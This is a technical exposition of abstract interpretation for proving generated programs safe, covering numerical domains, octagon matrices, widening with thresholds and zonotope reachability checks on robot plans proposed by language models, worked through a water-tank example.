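To save time, analyzers often use functions weaker than the best one. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, show how this can prevent a proof, using their own small example programs. In one, x and y start at 0, and each round of a loop adds y to x, adds 1 to y, and subtracts the new y from x. This lowers x by 1 each round, so x never exceeds 0. Gomber et al. analyzed the program with ELINA, a library of numerical domains, using octagons, which store bounds on single variables and on sums and differences of two variables.

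Just before the subtraction, ELINA had derived x ≤ 10, y ≥ 1 and x − y ≤ −1, among other constraints. The new value of x is x − y, so the third constraint gives x ≤ −1. But to save time, ELINA computes this assignment from the ranges of x and y alone and gets x ≤ 10 − 1 = 9, which is sound but too weak to prove x ≤ 0. Finding the best bounds would require solving a separate optimization problem for each constraint the domain can store, and the number of these constraints grows with the square of the number of variables.

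Their other program starts with x = 30 and y = 10, and repeatedly sets x to x + y and then y to 2y. The difference x − y is 20 after every round. Between the two assignments, x − 2y = 20, which an octagon cannot store because of the coefficient 2. Applying even the best function for each assignment separately therefore loses the relation, and the analyzer has to treat the pair as one step to keep it. Gomber and colleagues built a tool, AbsEvolve, that merges such sequences where it can. It searches only among sound results, so a user can stop it early and lose only precision. It found the most precise invariants up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

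The tank program also temporarily breaks its main relation, r + t = 10, in the middle of a step. After r := r − 1 and before t := t + 1, the total is 9. A domain that can store r + t = 9 can represent this intermediate state, but the temporary violation is a good reason to look for invariants at the top of the loop and to lift each rule as a whole.

### Products, machine numbers, arrays and library calls

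Generated programs contain many operations other than linear arithmetic on whole numbers. *Static analysis by abstract interpretation of concurrent programs* (Miné, 2013) describes three ways to handle a product in a domain of linear constraints. Suppose the program sets z := x·y, with x in [0, 10] and y in [2, 3]. The analyzer can let z take any value, multiply the ranges to get z in [0, 30], or linearize by replacing the product with linear bounds, here 2x ≤ z ≤ 3x. If the program later checks that x ≤ 1, the linear bounds give z ≤ 3, while the range still allows values up to 30.

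Such bounds exist for any product of two variables with known ranges. If x is at least a and y is at least c, then (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac

The right-hand side is linear because a and c are constants. The other three combinations of a bound on x with a bound on y give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. Squares need separate treatment because range arithmetic treats the two factors as independent. Baldan and colleagues analyze a loop that squares x for values from −4 to 4. The standard range analysis puts the square in [−16, 16], though a square is never negative. Treating negative and non-negative x separately gives [0, 16].

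Machine integers have a fixed number of bits, and results that do not fit may wrap around. An unsigned 8-bit number runs from 0 to 255. If x is in [250, 255], then x + 10 is in [260, 265] before wrapping and in [4, 9] after it. But x + 3 is in [253, 258], and only some of those values exceed 255. The possible results after wrapping are 253, 254, 255, 0, 1 and 2, and the smallest ordinary range that contains them is [0, 255]. The equation y = x + 3 may also no longer hold, since y can be either x + 3 or x − 253. A translator that used unlimited integers would be unsound, because it could miss an error like the one in the audio driver, where a large negative count became 17.

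Analyzers usually handle overflow by first checking whether the true result fits in the integer type. If it does, the ordinary formulas apply. If it may not, the analyzer has to include the wrapped values. For signed integers in C, it should also raise an alarm, because the C standard leaves the program's behavior after such an overflow undefined. Python's integers grow as needed, but the numerical library NumPy uses fixed-width integers, so a generated Python program can contain both kinds. Zuo and colleagues model numbers as strings of bits, which builds wrap-around into the analysis. They mention bytecode and compiled x86 programs as uses.

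Floating-point numbers add a small error to almost every operation. Miné models the sum x + y as

[1 − ε, 1 + ε] × (x + y) + [−δ, δ]

where ε bounds the relative error and δ the absolute one. For the usual 64-bit format, ε is 2^−53. This sounds negligible, but adding 0.1 ten times in Python gives 0.9999999999999999, so a rule that waits for a level of exactly 1.0 would never apply. And if the tank program moved 0.1 litres at a time in floating point, r + t = 10 would no longer be inductive. Each step could shift the total slightly, and in Miné's error model nothing prevents the shifts from adding up. Counting tenths of a litre in integers avoids the problem.

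Floating-point variables can also hold NaN ("not a number"), for which both x < 1 and x ≥ 1 are false. If x could be NaN, the translator must not assume x ≥ 1 in the `else` branch of a test for x < 1. In its own arithmetic, the analyzer must either use exact fractions or round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

For a short array, the analyzer can treat each entry as a separate variable. If it can determine the exact index, an assignment replaces that entry's range. Otherwise, the range of every entry that the index might select expands to include the new values. For example, if four entries are 0 and the program writes 5 to entry 1 or 2, those two get the range [0, 5] and the others stay at 0. For long arrays, one range can represent all the entries, and a write can enlarge that range but never shrink it. In Python, two names can refer to the same list, so a write through one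 name can affect later reads through the other.

The analyzer must assume that a call to an unknown library can return any value, unless the documentation gives a range it can use. Miné, for example, assumes only that a sine lies in [−1, 1]. The call may have other effects, such as changing a list passed to it or raising an exception, and the lifted version has to allow for these too.

### The safe default

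The translator can replace any code it cannot handle with an operation meaning "any value may result". For an assignment, this operation discards everything known about the variable on the left. For a block of code, it discards everything known about each variable the block might change, or about all variables if the translator cannot determine which ones those are. If the code might jump elsewhere, for example by raising an exception, the graph also needs an arrow to each place where execution might continue.

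The analyzer can safely ignore a condition, because a condition only removes states and leaving it out just keeps extra ones. Ignoring an assignment is unsafe, because the variable then keeps its old value in the analysis while the real program changes it. A later section describes a translator for generated controllers that made this mistake.

Suppose a generated controller contains the line `t = min(t + q, 10)`, and the translator has no rule for `min`. If the translator skips the line, the analyzer may wrongly report that t stays at 0. If the translator instead discards all information about t, the analyzer raises a false alarm, which only wastes the time someone spends checking it. A better translation uses the fact that `min` returns a value no larger than either argument. The translator discards the old information about t and then adds the constraint t ≤ 10, which is enough to rule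 out an overflow on this line. A short list of such facts about common functions can remove many false alarms, provided that each fact is true for every input. The fact about `min` does not hold if an argument can be NaN.

### Source code, bytecode or a rule language

The translator needs the default more often for some languages than for others. Python source is hard to lift because `a + b` may add numbers, join strings or call a function that the program defines, depending on what `a` and `b` are when the line runs. Python does not enforce type annotations, so the translator has to work out the types itself or give up precision. Python's bytecode, the simpler instructions that the standard interpreter executes, makes jumps and the order of evaluation explicit, so the translator has fewer forms to cover. But its addition instruction is just as ambiguous, and the instruction set changes between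 versions of Python.

C source declares the type of each variable, which usually determines integer widths on a given machine. The main difficulties are pointers, through which one line can change a variable that it doesn't name, and operations whose result the standard doesn't fully specify. Analyzing the compiled machine code avoids the second problem, because the compiler has already selected instructions for those operations, and a proof then also accounts for any mistakes the compiler made. But names and most types are gone from machine code, so the translator has to recover variables from registers and memory addresses.

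Small differences between languages also matter. Integer division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python, which rounds down, and −3 in C, which rounds towards zero. A translator that used the C rule for a Python program could compute a range that excludes the real result.

In a restricted rule language, translation is almost trivial. The tank program might look like this:

```
start    r = 10, t = 0
pump     when r >= 1:   r := r - 1, t := t + 1
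return   when t >= 1:   r := r + 1, t := t - 1
```

Each rule becomes one transfer function, and if the language allows only linear conditions and updates, no rule needs the default. But many programs can't be written in such a language, and a model trained on little code in that language will probably make more mistakes. Another program must also execute the rules or translate them into ordinary code, and the safety argument depends on that program being correct.

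A compromise is for the analyzer to accept only a small part of Python, such as integer variables, comparisons and linear assignments, and to reject everything else with a message that identifies the line. This suits generated code because the model can rewrite the rejected line in seconds, whereas the owner of a million lines of existing C has to analyze the code more or less as it stands.

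## Choosing a numerical domain

A numerical domain determines which constraints the analyzer can store. If a proof needs a constraint that the domain can't store, the analyzer raises an alarm on a safe program. General polyhedra can store any linear constraint, so they avoid many of these false alarms, but the analysis may run out of time or memory. The proof for the tank program needs r + t = 10, so we want the domain that uses the least time and memory among those that can store this relation.

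The table lists five domains in order of expressive power and shows how the memory and time each needs grow with n, the number of variables in the program. The growth rates come from Miné's tutorial.

| Domain | Constraints | What the computer stores | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a ≤ x ≤ b | two bounds per variable | n | n |
| Zones | also x − y ≤ c | a matrix with n + 1 rows | n² | n³ |
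| Octagons | also ±x ± y ≤ c | a matrix with 2n rows | n² | n³ |
| Template polyhedra | bounds on m linear expressions chosen beforehand | m bounds | m | polynomial |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequalities | constraints, corner points and directions | exponential in practice | exponential in practice |

### Intervals and zones

Intervals give each variable its own range, as in the earlier sections. In the tank program, no inductive invariant of this kind gives t an upper bound. Such an invariant is a box that contains the starting state (10, 0) and that no rule leads out of. If the box contains (10, k), it also contains (9, k + 1), because the pump leads there. The box therefore allows both r = 10 and t = k + 1, and since its two ranges are independent, it also contains (10, k + 1). Repeating this step from k = 0 puts (10, 1), (10, 2), (10, 3) and so on into the box, so t has no upper bound.

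Zones add upper bounds on the differences between variables, which helps when variables increase together. In Miné's example, a loop starts with I = 1 and X = 0 and adds 1 to both while I ≤ 1000. An interval analysis finds that I ends at 1001, but it finds no upper bound for X because the loop never tests X. A zone analysis also finds that I − X = 1, so X ends at 1000. The domain stores bounds on differences in a matrix. To store bounds on single variables in the same matrix, it adds an artificial variable that always equals 0, so x ≤ 5 becomes x − 0 ≤ 5.

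In the tank program, r and t move in opposite directions, and zones do no better than intervals. Writing states as (r, t), the difference t − r is k − 10 in (10, k), k − 9 in (10, k + 1), and k − 8 in (9, k + 1). Any zone that contains the first and last of these states also contains the middle one, so every inductive zone contains the same endless sequence of states as the box.

### Octagons

Octagons add bounds on sums, and in two dimensions they have at most eight sides. The tank program needs bounds on sums because (10, k) and (9, k + 1) both contain k + 10 litres, while (10, k + 1) contains k + 11. An octagon can therefore store the inductive invariant found earlier, r + t = 10. Adding r ≥ 0 keeps it inductive, because only the pump lowers r, and only when r ≥ 1. Together, the two constraints imply t ≤ 10.

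To store sums in a matrix of differences, the analyzer uses two copies of each variable, one with each sign, so that r + t becomes r − (−t). With n variables, the matrix has 2n rows and 2n columns. Each entry is an upper bound on the column's value minus the row's value. For the tank invariant, with a dash where there is no bound, the matrix is:

| | r | −r | t | −t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 0 | – | −10 |
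| −r | – | 0 | 10 | – |
| t | – | −10 | 0 | – |
| −t | 10 | – | – | 0 |

The 10 in row −t and column r means r − (−t) ≤ 10, or r + t ≤ 10. The other 10 means t − (−r) ≤ 10, which is the same constraint. The two entries of −10 both mean r + t ≥ 10. The 0 in row r and column −r means −r − r ≤ 0, or r ≥ 0.

The matrix has a dash in row −t, column t, so it gives no direct bound on t, but its other entries imply one. We can read the matrix as a map of one-way roads, where each entry is the length of the road from its row's label to its column's. Following a route means adding the constraints along it, and the middle terms cancel. The route from −t to r to −r to t has length 10 + 0 + 10 = 20, so t − (−t) ≤ 20, or t ≤ 10.

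Shortest-path closure replaces every entry by the length of the shortest route. The usual method is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. It takes each label k in turn and updates every entry with

m[i, j] := min(m[i, j], m[i, k] + m[k, j])

The safety check uses the same algorithm. To test whether the invariant overlaps the unsafe region t ≥ 11, the analyzer writes the constraint −t − t ≤ −22 into row t and column −t. This adds an edge that closes the path into a loop of length 10 + 0 + 10 − 22 = −2. Adding the constraints around the loop cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −2, so no state satisfies them all. After the algorithm runs, such a loop produces a negative number on the diagonal.

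If variables can take fractional values, every contradictory set of octagon constraints produces a negative loop. With whole numbers, a contradiction may not produce one, so the analyzer needs an extra step to detect it. For example, x = y and x + y = 1 are both true only when x = y = 1/2, so no whole numbers satisfy them, but the loops have length 0. The analyzer can detect this contradiction by rounding 2x ≤ 1 to x ≤ 0 and 2x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 1. Skipping the rounding can cause false alarms but can't make the analyzer miss a reachable state.

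Computing shortest paths also misses one kind of implied constraint. At the start of the tank program, the matrix contains 2r ≤ 20 and 2t ≤ 0, but no path connects the copies of r with the copies of t. The analyzer therefore adds pairs of single-variable bounds and halves the result, which gives r + t ≤ (20 + 0)/2 = 10. After one pump step, the same calculation gives (18 + 2)/2 = 10. To join the two states, the analyzer takes the larger entry at each position, so the join keeps the bound r + t ≤ 10. Without the halving step, the join would be the box that contains the impossible state (10, 1).

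For 1,000 variables, the matrix has 4 million entries, and one full closure makes 8 billion updates. If only one constraint changes, a faster version updates just the affected entries, in time proportional to n². The domain can't store relations between three variables or with coefficients other than 1 and −1.

### A pump that octagons cannot handle

Suppose r counts two-litre bottles instead of litres. Each pump step empties one bottle into the tank, so it subtracts 1 from r and adds 2 to t. We also drop the return rule, because exchanging one litre from the tank for a full bottle would create water. The program starts at (10, 0), moves to (9, 2) and then (8, 4), and stops pumping at (0, 20). The tank never holds more than 20 litres, but no inductive octagon gives t an upper bound. If an inductive octagon contains (10, k), it must also contain (9, k + 2), the state after one pump step. The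 table compares these two states with (10, k + 1).

| Expression | (10, k) | (9, k + 2) | (10, k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| t | k | k + 2 | k + 1 |
| t − r | k − 10 | k − 7 | k − 9 |
| r + t | k + 10 | k + 11 | k + 11 |
| 2r + t | k + 20 | k + 20 | k + 21 |

An octagon can limit only the first four expressions. In each of those rows, the last value lies within the range of the other two, so the octagon also contains (10, k + 1). Since it contains (10, 0), it must also contain (10, 1), (10, 2) and so on without end.

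The fifth row gives the missing invariant, the polyhedron 2r + t = 20 with r ≥ 0. It is inductive because the pump leaves 2r + t unchanged, since 2(r − 1) + (t + 2) = 2r + t. It gives t = 20 − 2r ≤ 20.

### Template and general polyhedra

If we know in advance that 2r + t matters, template polyhedra are enough. The user fixes a list of linear expressions, and the analyzer finds an upper bound for each. In the bottle program, the expressions 2r + t and −r are enough, because the bounds 2r + t ≤ 20 and −r ≤ 0 imply t ≤ 20. The analyzer finds the tightest bounds by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. The analyzer loses every relation that these bounds don't imply.

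Good candidates for the list include the expressions that appear in the program and in the property to prove. Miné also describes a proposal by Seladji to run the program a few times and choose expressions by a statistical analysis of the states. Choosing expressions this way doesn't affect soundness, because the list only determines which expressions the analyzer tries to bound. A language model could suggest expressions too, and a useless suggestion would only slow the analysis.

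With general polyhedra, the analysis finds the coefficients of the constraints itself, so the user does not have to list them in advance. Miné analyzes a loop that starts with X = 2 and, in each of ten iterations, either adds 2 to X or subtracts 3. If I is the number of completed iterations, the analysis finds that 2 − 3I ≤ X ≤ 2 + 2I, so X ends between −28 and 22.

Most implementations store each polyhedron in two forms, as a list of constraints and as a list of corner points plus any directions in which the polyhedron extends forever. Adding a condition is easy with constraints, while joining two polyhedra is easy with corner points because the analyzer can merge the lists. Converting between the two forms can take a lot of time and memory because one can be much larger than the other. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 constraints but 2^20 corners, more than a million. Some implementations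 keep only the constraints and use linear programming and Fourier–Motzkin elimination instead, but the join then produces many redundant constraints that the analyzer has to remove.

A rate limiter from Miné's tutorial, modelled on real control code, shows how the domains differ in precision. In every round, the program reads an input between −128 and 128 and moves its output towards that input by at most D, which is between 0 and 16. The output always stays between −128 and 128. Intervals find no limit on it. Octagons need a list of candidate limits and return the smallest candidate that is at least 144 (128 + 16). They cannot prove the limit of 128 because the program computes R = X − S, which relates three variables, and an octagon constraint can relate only two. Polyhedra find the limit of 128 exactly.

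Sometimes a combination of domains that takes less computation works as well. Michael Karr's 1976 domain of linear equations uses Gaussian elimination and needs n² memory and n³ time. It can store both r + t = 10 and 2r + t = 20, but not r ≥ 0, which intervals can supply. An analyzer that runs the two domains together can therefore prove both tank programs safe. But if the tank could leak, the first program would satisfy only r + t ≤ 10, and Karr's domain would yield no equation.

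A more expressive domain usually gives a more precise result, but Miné notes that nothing guarantees this. One reason is that widening, which forces the iteration to stop, can discard different constraints in different domains.

### Keeping the cost down

Large programs have too many variables for a single octagon, so an analyzer can divide them into small overlapping groups, called packs, and keep one octagon for each. *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2004) describes how the analyzer Astrée chooses packs for flight-control software. In each block of code, Astrée groups variables that appear together in an expression that is probably linear. For `X = Y + (Z & 2)`, it groups X and Y but leaves out Z, because the bitwise operator `&` is not linear. It also adds every variable that the block increments or decrements. The tank program depends on this second rule, since r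 and t never appear in the same assignment.

The largest program had 400,000 lines and 82,000 variables. A single octagon over all the variables would need about 27 billion entries. Astrée instead made 12,964 packs averaging 3.3 variables each, which together need fewer than a million entries. The packs share bounds on single variables but no relations, so a proof that needs to combine relations from two packs may fail.

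The table gives run times on a 2 GHz processor in 2004. Conventional code generators, not language models, produced these C programs.

| Lines of C | Time without octagons | False alarms | Time with octagons | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 75 s | 8 | 160 s | 8 |
| 70,000 | 3 h 17 min | 58 | 1 h 16 min | 0 |
| 70,000 | 18 min | 4 | 30 min | 4 |
| 226,000 | 7 h 8 min | 165 | 6 h 36 min | 1 |
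| 400,000 | 20 h 31 min | 804 | 13 h 52 min | 0 |

With octagons, each pass over the largest program took 520 seconds instead of 429, but the analysis needed only 96 passes instead of 172 because the extra relations let it prove some bounds stable earlier. The number of alarms fell sharply in three programs and stayed the same in the other two. Miné's team had designed the packing rules for this family of programs, which repeat similar patterns. Code from a language model is likely to be less uniform, so the rules might choose worse packs for it.

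Decomposed polyhedra use a similar idea without a fixed grouping. If no constraint connects one group of variables with another, the analyzer can store a separate polyhedron for each group without losing precision. For example, a 20-dimensional box has more than a million corners, but splitting its variables into ten pairs gives ten polyhedra with four corners each, or 40 in total. When an assignment connects two groups, the analyzer merges them. ELINA, the library from the previous section's octagon example, works this way. Decomposition helps little if the program connects most of its variables.

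Another approach is to design domains between zones and polyhedra. *Scalable Program Analysis* (Su, 2026) presents one, Template DBM, for checking that C programs stay within their memory buffers. If each array entry takes four bytes, entry i begins at offset 4i, and neither zones nor octagons can relate the offset to i. Template DBM adds rows and columns to the zone matrix for multiples such as 4i, with multipliers from a short list chosen beforehand. With K multipliers, adding one constraint takes time proportional to K⁴n², and three multipliers were enough in Su's experiments. The domain can miss a consequence if an intermediate step needs a multiplier that isn't on the list.

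Template DBM stores constraints of the form ax − by ≤ c, where a and b are not negative, so it can't store 2r + t = 20. If the bottle program counted emptied bottles, e, instead of full ones, the relation would be t − 2e = 0, which the domain can store. A generator that can choose its variables could therefore make its program easier to verify.

### Congruences and zonotopes

Congruences record facts about remainders, such as "t is even", and need only two numbers per variable. In the bottle program, t starts at 0 and rises by 2, so it is always even. If that program contained the flush rule, which applies only when t = 7, a congruence analysis would show that the rule never runs. Intervals and octagons can't exclude t = 7, because it lies between reachable values. The polyhedron 2r + t = 20 contains the point t = 7, r = 6.5, so an analyzer using it can exclude t = 7 only if it also uses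 the fact that r is a whole number. Congruences give no upper or lower limits, so an analyzer would normally combine them with another domain.

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_k, called generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_k g_k, with each β between −1 and 1

The line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 20) in the bottle program has centre (5, 10) and one generator, (5, −10). The analyzer applies a linear update by transforming the centre and each generator. It adds the uncertainty in another zonotope by adding the centres and appending the generators. Both operations are exact and fast, though the list of generators grows with every addition. Conditions are harder to handle because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and cutting off one side usually leaves a shape that isn't. Constrained zonotopes solve this by adding linear equations between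 the βs, but they require more computation. Plain zonotopes therefore suit systems that move almost linearly and have few branches.

### Zonotopes for robots directed by language models

Robots largely fit this description. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) used zonotopes to check motion plans from GPT-4o. Given the robot's position, its distance readings and the distance to the goal, the model returned the speeds and turning rates for the next three or five steps. These are plans rather than programs, but the check has the same form as for code. The software computes a set that contains every position the robot could reach and compares it with the obstacles.

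The software models the robot's motion from 600 recorded steps of noisy movement in an empty space, rather than from hand-written equations. It fits a linear model to these data around each planned command. It applies the model to the current zonotope, then adds one zonotope each for the noise, the model's errors on the recorded data, and possible errors between the recorded points.

The software then uses a linear program to check whether the result overlaps an obstacle. If it does, the software adjusts the commands to move the zonotope away and checks again. If it can't find a safe plan in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends with a stop.

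Hafez and colleagues tested this on a simulated small wheeled robot (a TurtleBot3) and a real model car, and report no collisions. On an ordinary laptop processor, a check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. GPT-4o's usage limits allowed at most 1.5 plans per second, so the check was not the bottleneck. An alternative filter that looked only one step ahead needed a 0.5-metre margin around obstacles, compared with 0.1 metres for the zonotope check, and still allowed some collisions.

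The guarantee holds only if the noise stays within its stated limits, the obstacles stand still and the robot senses all of them at once. The data must also be sufficient to determine how abruptly the robot's behaviour can change. This last assumption is the weakest, since an estimate from 600 steps could be too low, and the zonotope might then omit a reachable position. Hafez and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

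A follow-up paper, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026), paired a camera-equipped four-legged robot with a small car that had no camera. One model described the camera image, a second proposed moves, and a zonotope check decided whether to allow them. The check allowed motion in 39.8 percent of 1,953 decision cycles, which lasted about 65 seconds in total. In front of a stairwell, it allowed no motion for 361 cycles, although no obstacle stood in the way, because the computed set left the corridor that the system had marked as safe. If obstacles had been the only unsafe region, the check would have allowed the robot to walk towards the stairs.

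The corridor came from the vision model's description, so a wrong description can still lead to an unsafe approval. Dwedar and colleagues leave experiments without the check to future work, so their results don't show how many accidents it prevented.

### From an alarm to the missing relation

For a generated program, it makes sense to start with a cheap domain and let the alarms show which relation is missing.

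1. Run the analysis with intervals. A cheap improvement is to remember the expression last assigned to each variable and simplify before computing ranges. In the largest program that Miné analyzed, this and a related simplification removed all of the 282 false alarms that remained with octagons switched on.
2. If there is an alarm, trace it back from the unsafe region to a state that the program can't reach. In the tank program, (9, 11) comes from (10, 10).
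3. Work out why the program can't reach that state. Here the reason is that (10, 10) contains twenty litres and the program started with ten. If the reason isn't obvious, look for an expression pr + qt, with p ≥ 0 and q > 0, that no rule increases. For the original program, p = q = 1 works, as the previous section showed. The bottle pump changes it by 2q − p, so p = 2 and q = 1 work.
4. Choose the cheapest domain that can store the relation. For a difference, use zones, and for a sum with coefficients of 1, use octagons. Karr's domain with intervals covers other equations, and a template covers a known inequality. If the coefficients are unknown, try general polyhedra.
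5. Apply that domain only to the variables in the relation, and run the analysis again.

Sometimes no linear relation is enough to prove a program safe. For example, a digital filter, which computes each output from earlier outputs, may stay within limits that neither intervals nor octagons can prove. Astrée handles this case with a special domain that stores ellipses. For other programs, the analyzer must split cases, which a later section explains.

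The search in step 3 can also fail because the program is unsafe. If we put the return rule back into the bottle program, the pump requires 2q ≤ p. The return rule changes the expression by p − q, so it requires p ≤ q, and both can't hold for a positive q. The program can go from (10, 0) to (9, 2), then to (10, 1), (9, 3) and (10, 2), gaining a litre with each pump and return until the tank overflows.

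## Computing the reachable states until they stop growing

An octagon can store the invariant of the tank program, but the analyzer still has to find it. The search works like the earlier listing of the eleven reachable states, with an abstract set in place of the list:

1. Let A be the abstract set that represents the starting states.
2. Apply every lifted rule to A and join the results with the starting set. Call the outcome G(A).
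3. If A contains G(A), return A.
4. Otherwise, replace A with the join of A and G(A), and go back to step 2.

The set returned in step 3 includes the starting states, and no rule leads out of it. It therefore contains every reachable state.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the final A is also the smallest inductive set that the domain can store, provided that no set in the domain can keep growing forever and every transfer function is the best one. Let J be any inductive set that the domain can store. J contains the starting states. If J contains A in some round, it also contains G(A), because the rules cannot produce more from A than from J, and no rule leads out of J. So J contains A in every round, including the last. Since this holds for every J, and the final A is itself inductive, the final A is the smallest such set.

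### Why the iteration may never stop

In most numerical domains, sets can grow forever. The previous section showed that no box with an upper bound on t is inductive for the tank program with the pump rule alone. With intervals, the range of t therefore grows from [0, 1] to [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on without end.

With octagons, the iteration does stop on this program, because r + t = 10 excludes states with extra water. It takes ten rounds for ten litres and would take 10,000 rounds for 10,000 litres. A loop that counts through every value of a 32-bit integer could need four billion rounds.

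### Widening

The Cousots' solution was to replace the join in step 4 with an operator that deliberately overshoots. They called it widening and wrote it ∇. Miné defines it by two conditions:

- x ∇ y contains both x and y.
- For every sequence y₀, y₁, y₂, …, the sequence that starts with x₀ = y₀ and continues with xₙ₊₁ = xₙ ∇ yₙ₊₁ stops changing after finitely many steps.

The iteration becomes Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∇ G(Aₙ). The second condition ensures that it reaches a point where Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ. Aₙ then contains G(Aₙ) by the first condition, so the test in step 3 succeeds.

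The crudest widening replaces the set with "any state at all" as soon as it grows, which meets both conditions but proves nothing about the program. The standard widening for intervals and octagons keeps the bounds from the previous round that still hold and drops the others. An octagon over n variables has at most 2n² bounds, and widening can drop each one only once, so with two variables the set can change at most eight times.

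Widening extrapolates from a few iterations. If the upper bound on t has risen from 0 to 1, the operator replaces it with infinity, and the next round checks whether the new set still grows. Until the set stops growing, it may lack reachable states, so an analyzer that runs out of time before then must not report it.

Because of such guesses, the analyzer sometimes fails to prove that a safe program is safe. Rice's theorem makes some of these failures unavoidable. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) adds that every sound analyzer that always stops returns no verdict on infinitely many correct programs.

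### The tank program with the pump alone

The table traces the octagon analysis of the pump rule. An octagon over r and t can bound four expressions, and each row gives the range of one of them. As before, we leave out the commands that change nothing.

| Expression | A₀ (start) | G(A₀) | A₁ = A₀ ∇ G(A₀) | G(A₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 9 to 10 | at most 10 | 0 to 10 |
| t | 0 | 0 to 1 | at least 0 | 0 to 10 |
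| r + t | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| r − t | 10 | 8 to 10 | at most 10 | −10 to 10 |

One pump step leads to (9, 1), and joining it with the starting state gives the third column. The join loosens the lower bounds on r and r − t and the upper bound on t, so widening drops these three bounds. The remaining constraints are r + t = 10, r ≤ 10, t ≥ 0 and r − t ≤ 10, the last of which follows from the others.

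The next round applies the pump to A₁. The pump's condition is r ≥ 1 and r + t = 10, so t is at most 9 before the step. After the step, r is at least 0 and t is at most 10. Every range in the last column lies within the corresponding range of A₁, so the iteration stops.

A₁ is sound, but it has no upper bound on t, so the analyzer can't yet rule out an overflow. The last column does have an upper bound, and the analyzer can use it because every reachable state is either a starting state or reached in one step from another reachable state. Since A₁ contains all the reachable states, G(A₁) does too, and so does their intersection. Taking this intersection, called a decreasing iteration, recovers r ≥ 0 and t ≤ 10, so the program is safe.

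The analyzer can stop after any number of decreasing steps, because every intermediate set is sound. It may need to force a stop, since the improvements can continue forever. Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and repeatedly sets x to 0.5x + 3. If the analyzer has found x ≤ 8, decreasing iterations lower this bound to 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6 without reaching it. Some analyzers stop after a fixed number of steps. Others use a narrowing operator, which in its usual form replaces only infinite bounds, so it can improve each bound at most once.

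### Adding the return rule

Putting the return rule back makes no new states reachable, because returning a litre only undoes an earlier pump step. The first round is the same as before, since the return rule can't apply when t = 0. Widening again produces A₁, with r + t = 10, r ≤ 10 and t ≥ 0.

The decreasing iteration now fails. The return rule requires t ≥ 1 and lowers t by 1. In A₁, t has no upper bound, so it still has none after the subtraction. Joining this result with the others gives G(A₁) = A₁, so the intersection removes nothing, and the analyzer raises a false alarm.

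A₁ contains the impossible state (−1, 11). With the pump alone, the program could reach it only from (0, 10), where the condition r ≥ 1 blocks the pump, so the decreasing step removes it. With the return rule, (−1, 11) also follows from (−2, 12), which follows from (−3, 13), and so on. Each impossible state has another as its predecessor, so repeating the decreasing step can't remove them. In general, decreasing iterations can't get below a fixed point, and here widening has gone past the least fixed point and reached a larger one.

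### Thresholds

A gentler widening uses a list of preset values, called thresholds. When a bound loosens, the analyzer moves it to the next threshold, up for an upper bound and down for a lower one. The analyzer drops a bound only when no thresholds are left in that direction. The iteration still ends because the list is finite.

With both rules and the thresholds 0 and 10, the run is:

| Expression | A₀ | G(A₀) | A₁ | G(A₁) | A₂ | G(A₂) |
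|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 9 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| t | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| r + t | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| r − t | 10 | 8 to 10 | 0 to 10 | −2 to 10 | at most 10 | −10 to 10 |

In the first round, the lower bound on r falls from 10 to 9, and widening moves it to 0. The upper bound on t rises from 0 to 1, and widening moves it to 10. The lower bound on r − t falls to 8, and widening moves it to 0 as well. Together with r + t = 10, this last bound restricts A₁ to the states from (10, 0) to (5, 5), which excludes the reachable state (4, 6). In the next round, r − t can be −2, and no threshold lies below that, so widening drops the bound. A₂ passes the test, and its whole-number states are exactly the eleven reachable ones.

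Either threshold would have been enough by itself. If the analyzer keeps r ≥ 0, then r + t = 10 implies t ≤ 10, and vice versa. With intervals, no list of thresholds could help, because the upper bound on t would rise past all of them.

The octagon matrix stores the bound on 2t instead of t, so the threshold 10 for t has to appear as 20. The analyzer computes shortest-path closure before applying rules or joining sets, but it must not feed the closed form of a widened matrix into the next widening. Miné shows why with a program in which x and y never differ by more than 1 but can both grow without limit. Widening drops the bound on x, closure computes a new one from the bound on y, and the next round does the same with the roles reversed, so the bounds rise from 2 to 3 to 4 and never settle. The analyzer should apply the rules to a closed copy and widen the original.

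### How a harmless edit can change the verdict

The return rule made no new state reachable, but adding it caused the analysis to raise a false alarm where it had previously found a proof. Even a smaller change can have this effect. If the translator had kept the commands that change nothing, the decreasing iteration would have failed with the pump alone, because those commands copy every impossible state of A₁ into G(A₁).

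Monniaux and Seidl (2026) call this behaviour brittleness and give a similar example in *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited*. A counter i starts at 0, and a loop raises it by 1 while i < N. Widening followed by narrowing finds the correct limit, N. They then change the loop so that it may also do nothing in any iteration and halves i once i reaches N. The counter still never exceeds N, but the analysis no longer finds any upper limit.

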